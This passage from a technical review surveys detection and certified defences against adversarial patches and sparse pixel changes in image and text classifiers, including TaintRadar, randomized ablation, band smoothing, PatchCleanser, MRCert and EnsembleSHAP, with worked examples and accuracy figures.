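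Their remedy smooths the training loss by replacing the all-or-nothing correct label with softer probabilities and using a loss like that of sTRADES. They report that this prevents the collapse and narrows the gap with 20-step training.

### Finding and covering a suspicious region

The defences described so far change the classifier. TaintRadar, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) present in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, leaves the classifier unchanged and checks each image for a patch. It relies on the observation that covering the region responsible for a prediction usually weakens that prediction more when the region is a patch than when it is part of a real object.

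Simply covering the most influential region would cause too many false alarms, because it might hide the whole dog in a photograph of a dog. TaintRadar therefore narrows the region first:

1. Use a map similar to Grad-CAM to find the region that supports the predicted class and suppresses the others.
2. Cover that region, run the classifier again and note the K classes whose logits rise most. These are the classes that the region was suppressing.
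3. For each of the K classes, map the region that suppresses it.
4. Keep only the area that all K maps share. A patch suppresses many classes from one place, so its maps overlap. In an ordinary photograph they are scattered and share little.
5. Cover the shared area and run the classifier once more. Raise an alarm if the original class falls too far in the ranking.

Li and colleagues set the thresholds using only ordinary images, aiming for a 6% false alarm rate. For photographs classified by VGG16, they report detecting more than 93% of successful patch attacks, though their detailed results include rates near 80% for some patches designed to work at several sizes. On a face recognition network, TaintRadar detected 73.4% of attacks with adversarial eyeglasses, compared with 0.7% for SentiNet.

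In a test with a printed patch beside a banana, the check detected 88.6% of the video frames in which the attack worked and raised one false alarm in 600 clean frames. It takes about 0.08 seconds per image.

False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. The false-alarm rate on held-out photographs was 6.25%. If one image in 1,000 contains a patch, a system with that rate raises about 62 false alarms for every patch it detects, even if it detects them all.

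### When the attacker knows about the detector

Li and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptive attack, in which the adversary knows the network and the detector. In one, the adversary designs a patch both to fool the classifier and to draw TaintRadar's map away from the patch. These aims conflicted, and no more than 10% of attacks both succeeded and escaped detection.

The other kind of attack exploits the ranking in the last step. The adversary picks a wrong class that the classifier already ranks highly, so covering the patch lowers its rank only slightly. TaintRadar still caught 91.8% of such attacks when one patch had to work on images of many classes. The detection rate fell to 68.4% when the adversary made patches for images of a single class, so roughly 250 of 789 successful attacks went undetected.

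Li and colleagues say that these attacks have no significant impact, but an adversary who can try several patches needs only one to escape detection. The detector does limit which wrong class the adversary can choose, which matters if only a particular error is useful. For example, an adversary who wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign can't settle for whichever class ranks second.

The defence's designers also devised these attacks themselves. Li and colleagues note that adaptive attacks broke two earlier defences, one that looks for a dense cluster of influential pixels and one that smooths areas where pixel values change sharply.

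### Does protecting one region move the attack to the next?

The benefit of protecting the most sensitive region depends on how much worse the next most sensitive one is for the adversary. In the earlier linear classifier, with weights (4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a score of 2, an adversary who can control any one feature needs an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 to attack through feature 1. If the defender protects that feature, the adversary turns to feature 2 and needs a budget of 1. Protecting both features raises the required budget to 2.

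If all six weights were equal, protecting one feature wouldn't raise the budget at all. Spreading the weight more evenly therefore somewhat reduces the benefit of guarding the top-ranked region. A defender can rule out every attack on a prediction only by protecting all the features in at least one AXp.

A direct test on a neural network would protect the top-ranked region, run a new attack on the rest of the input, and compare the result with protecting a random region of the same size. The blanking experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues comes close but lacks the random-region comparison. After they blanked an area that attacks had used, new attacks still worked on more than half of the blood cell images and nearly all the cat images, so the adversary could often succeed by changing other parts of the image.

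Displacement can also happen between parties that share a classifier. When Pang and colleagues retrained a classifier against one party's dominating inputs, the other party gained influence.

Sparse training seems to have moved the weakness from scattered pixels to solid blocks. Rao and colleagues had more success at keeping the weakness from moving, because their training searched for a new patch position each time. It protected better than training on random positions. This kind of training can protect against an attack that moves to a new position, but only if the search can find that position.

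## What can be guaranteed when the adversary controls a bounded region?

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. Verifiers can prove this for a chosen set of features, but they run out of time on large networks.

Another family of defences scales further because its proofs only require counting. The defender runs an ordinary network many times, each time on a partial view of the input, and treats each output as a vote. If the adversary controls a small region, many views contain none of it, so the adversary cannot change those votes.

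If the region appears in at most t views, the leading class can lose at most t votes and a rival can gain at most t, so a lead of more than 2t votes is safe. With 100 views and a region that appears in at most 20 of them, a vote of 75 to 25 can shift no further than 55 to 45. A vote of 65 to 35 could become 45 to 55, so it gets no certificate.

Papers on these defences report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the defended classifier gets right without an attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and can also certify. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this makes certified accuracy a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

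### Any few pixels: randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, defend against an adversary who can change any r pixels. Each view keeps m of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no information". The probability that a view includes at least one altered pixel is

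1 − C(d − r, m) / C(d, m)

where C(d, m) counts all the possible views and C(d − r, m) counts those that avoid every altered pixel. An attack can change each class's share of the vote by at most this probability. A class is therefore safe if its share exceeds one half by more than that.

For example, suppose each view keeps 45 of a digit image's 784 pixels. If the adversary can change 8 pixels, the probability that a view includes at least one of them is 0.378, so a class needs more than 87.8% of the vote to be guaranteed. For 11 pixels it needs about 98%. For 12 pixels the probability exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing. Smaller views would allow guarantees against more changed pixels, but the network classifies them less accurately, and with only 5 pixels per view its accuracy on digits was 32%.

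There are too many possible views to try them all, so Levine and Feizi sample 10,000 per certificate. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy with ablation | Median number of pixels certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
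| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

Misclassified images count as failures in the median, so at least half of all CIFAR-10 test images stay correctly classified after any change to any 7 pixels. This is well below the 20 pixels that adversaries could change in the CIFAR-10 tests of sparse training.

### One patch: derandomized smoothing

A 5 × 5 patch alters 25 pixels, too many for randomized ablation on small images. But the pixels of a patch are grouped together, and a defender can exploit this by grouping the visible pixels too. On an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, a view of four random pixels includes part of the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a view of one 2 × 2 block.

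Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, got their best results from vertical bands. A band s pixels wide starts at each column of the image, wrapping around at the edge, and the network classifies each band separately. A patch p pixels wide touches p + s − 1 bands.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, is classified using bands 4 pixels wide, and the patch is 5 pixels wide. A patch covering columns 10 to 14 touches the bands that start at columns 7 to 14, which is 8 of the 32 bands. The patch therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes, or of exactly 16 if ties go to the leading class. The network may vote for several classes or none when its prediction is uncertain, but each band still changes a class's total by at most one.

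With only 32 views, the defender can run the network on all of them. This makes the certificate certain and takes 32 runs instead of 10,000 or more. The number of views a patch can affect depends only on its width, so the same certificate also covers an adversary who controls five whole adjacent columns, or 160 pixels.

Accuracy is lower because each band shows only an eighth of the image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 83.8% and certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch was 57.6%. On ImageNet, with a 42 × 42 patch, the figures were 44.6% and 13.9%. Vision transformers classify partial images more accurately. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three later smoothing defences with clean accuracies of 69% to 71% on ImageNet and certified accuracies of 38% to 41% against a 32 × 32 patch.

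### Covering the patch: double masking

*PatchCleanser* (2021) does the opposite, hiding a small part of the image and keeping the rest. It works with any classifier and doesn't require the patch's location, but it does require a limit on the patch's size.

The defender first chooses a set of masks such that any allowed patch fits entirely under at least one of them. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, according to *PatchCURE* (2023), a later and faster defence of the same kind. In a one-dimensional image of ten pixels, for example, masks over pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10 cover any patch two pixels wide.

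To classify an image, the defender then follows three steps:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the predictions agree, output that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, leave it in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all these predictions match the first, output that class.
3. If no mask passes this test, output the majority class.

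A clean image gets a certificate if the classifier gives the correct class under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself.

To see why this is enough, suppose an adversary adds a patch and mask A covers it. With A applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the prediction is correct whatever second mask is added. If the first round is unanimous, it is therefore unanimous for the correct class. A mask that gives a wrong class can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks is A, which restores the correct class. If the correct class is in the minority, A passes the second round, and if it is in the majority, step 3 outputs it.

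The proof fails for scattered changes, because a single mask cannot cover even two altered pixels if they are far apart.

### Any few features: feature partition aggregation

Randomized ablation handles scattered changes by sampling overlapping views of the input. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) instead divides the features into separate blocks, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. Each feature belongs to only one block, so an adversary who alters r features can change at most r votes. The prediction therefore cannot change if the winning class leads by more than 2r votes.

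The simplest example is the earlier toy classifier, which takes an equal vote of five features, with one feature per block. If at least four votes are correct, the prediction stays correct when any single vote is flipped.

This method, feature partition aggregation, also covers tampering with the training data. An adversary who corrupts a few features in every training record affects only the models that use those features. The paper reports stronger guarantees than randomized ablation and describes the method as particularly important when different sources supply different features.

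For example, suppose ten companies each supply one block, and nine of the ten models vote to approve a loan. An adversary who controls any three companies can change at most three votes, so the loan is still approved by at least 6 to 4. However, each model uses only one company's data, so the system may miss patterns that appear only when data from several companies are combined.

### How accurate are certified classifiers?

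The table gives results for images enlarged or cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. The PatchCleanser figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Zhou and colleagues. The patch covers 2% of the image, or 32 × 32 pixels, except in PatchCleanser's CIFAR-10 result, where it covers 2.4%.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
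|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 98.2% | 80.9% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 97.6% | 67.4% |
| VOT (smoothing) | 71.4% | 41.2% | 89.3% | 68.6% |

PatchCleanser loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy compared with an undefended vision transformer, which scored 84.8% on ImageNet in Lyu and colleagues' tests. They also quote 64.9% certified accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy for MSGreedyCutout, an earlier defence. Halving the patch's width to 16 pixels raises PatchCURE's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 53.4% to 63.5%.

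These defences need a lot of computation. With 36 masks, certifying one image takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert, or about 2.4 seconds per image. They cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

*CertMask* reports much higher certified accuracies of 75.5% on ImageNet and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, with only one round of masks. Exactly six masks cover each possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the method outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the majority class.

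The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but they don't prove that this rule always recovers the correct class. Suppose a patch causes the same wrong prediction in all but one of the views where it is visible. The correct class then appears seven times, but the wrong class has the majority, so the rule outputs it. The reported figures therefore can't be taken as guarantees of the same kind as PatchCleanser's.

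One round of masks can support a weaker guarantee, called certified detection, in which the defender can detect an attack but doesn't learn the correct class. If a clean image keeps its class under each mask applied alone, a patch can't make all the masked predictions agree on a wrong class, so the defender can detect the attack. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its method can certify detection for almost all the images it classifies correctly.

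A single round of masking does not necessarily require less computation. The formula in *CertMask* gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images for covering every 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks.

### When a mask hides the object itself

Results on photographs may not hold for images in which the object fills the frame. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for one network and 4.8% for another, because both networks often misclassified partly covered signs.

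Training the networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The results come from one training run per network and 2,000 of the 12,630 available images, but gains of more than 50 points are too large for chance to explain. How much a classifier can certify therefore depends heavily on whether it has learned to recognise partly hidden objects.

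### Certifying an image that already contains a patch

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. According to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which develops certified defences for classifiers that give an image several labels, the certification procedure is only for evaluation. A deployed classifier receives images that may already contain a patch.

Zhou and colleagues prove that existing masking defences can't certify their answer if the patch fools the underlying classifier. Covering the patch restores the original class, so the predictions disagree, and the certificate requires them to agree. PatchCleanser may still output the correct class, but the user has no proof that it is correct.

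MRCert uses up to four masks at once. If one mask gives a prediction that adding any three more masks does not change, MRCert certifies that prediction even when the image already contains a patch. The first mask can cover the existing patch, and the other three allow for a possible second one.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by attacking 500 ImageNet images with 16 × 16 patches. Among the images on which the patch fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% and PatchCURE for none. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert's share was 24.8%. PatchCURE still classified more of the 500 images correctly (62.2% against MRCert's 49.0% with the larger patch), so a user has to choose between getting more correct answers and knowing which ones to trust.

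### Guaranteeing that an attack leaves a trace

If the adversary alters more features than the certificate allows, the prediction may change. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a different guarantee for this case. If an attack succeeds against a classifier that votes over random views, the e features that the method reports as most important must include at least a certain number of the altered features.

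The importance of a feature is the share of views containing it that vote for the output class, divided by the number of features. These scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values computed on the vote share, under the paper's convention for very small feature sets. Computing the scores takes almost no extra work, because the classifier has already counted the votes.

The proof works because an attack can change a view's vote only if the view contains an altered feature. Suppose a text has 20 words, each view keeps four of them, and the original vote is 58% to 42%. To change the result, an adversary who alters one word must move at least 8% of all views to the wrong class. Only 20% of views contain that word, so the wrong class's share of those views must rise by at least 40 percentage points.

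Any other word shares only 3/19 of its views with the altered one, so its corresponding share can rise by at most 16 points. The altered word must therefore be among the top five unless at least five other words started 24 or more points ahead of it. The general theorem extends this argument to several altered features. The guarantee is stronger when the report lists more features and weaker when the adversary alters more.

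Wang and Jia tested the method on film reviews and news articles. In one experiment, the adversary planted a backdoor, a set of trigger words that the model had learned in training to associate with a wrong class. On a dataset of film reviews, the method's five highest-ranked words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the underlying model. Computing them for the full voting system would have taken far too long.

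The guarantee applies only to attacks that change the prediction, and it requires a limit on the number of altered features. Its size depends on the votes for the original input, so an investigator who has only the attacked text can't calculate it. The investigator can still use the ranking to decide where to look.

### What if the adversary controls more than expected?

A certificate gives no protection outside its stated limit. In the ten-pixel example, the masks cover every patch two pixels wide, but none covers a patch over pixels 3 to 5. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) describes the same weakness in PatchGuard, an older defence that loses its guarantee entirely if the patch is even slightly larger than expected.

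Voting over bands degrades more gradually. With bands 4 pixels wide, an image with a lead of 22 votes is certified against patches up to 7 pixels wide, and one with a lead of 26 is certified up to 9. The defender can calculate this limit for each image without retraining the network.

It is hard to know in advance how large a physical sticker will appear in an image. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from 15 metres away appears 48 pixels wide from 10 metres, unless the system rescales the image. A certificate for 32 pixels would then no longer apply as the car approached the sign.

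Several patches are harder to defend against than one. Two separate 5 × 5 patches on a CIFAR-10 image can touch 16 of the 32 bands, enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Zhou and colleagues' results imply that double masking's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 53.4% against one 32 × 32 patch to 15.6% against two. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any image against two 48 × 48 patches.

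A certificate also covers only one type of attack. When Levine and Feizi attacked their band classifier with small changes to every pixel, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate only proves that an attack of the covered type can't change it.

### How far are the guarantees from what attacks achieve?

Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack. The gap can be wide: for randomized ablation on digit images, the median certificate covers 8 pixels, while the median attack had to change 31. Part of the gap may exist because the attack, a black-box method from before 2020, was weak. Later sparse attacks on ordinary networks needed to change far fewer pixels than earlier ones.

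On road signs, the networks trained with masks were 80.9% and 85.7% accurate under a real patch attack, compared with certified accuracies of 53.5% and 60.0%. The adversary had designed those patches against the undefended networks. Patches designed against the defence might lower accuracy further, but not below the certified figures.

A low certified accuracy can be a poor guide to how a classifier performs under actual attacks. The original PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of the signs for the first network, but that network classified 72.8% correctly under the patch attack. An image isn't certified if even one of its 666 masked predictions is wrong, whether or not any patch could exploit the error. The masks that cause wrong predictions show which areas the classifier needs to classify the image correctly, but a patch in those areas might still fail.
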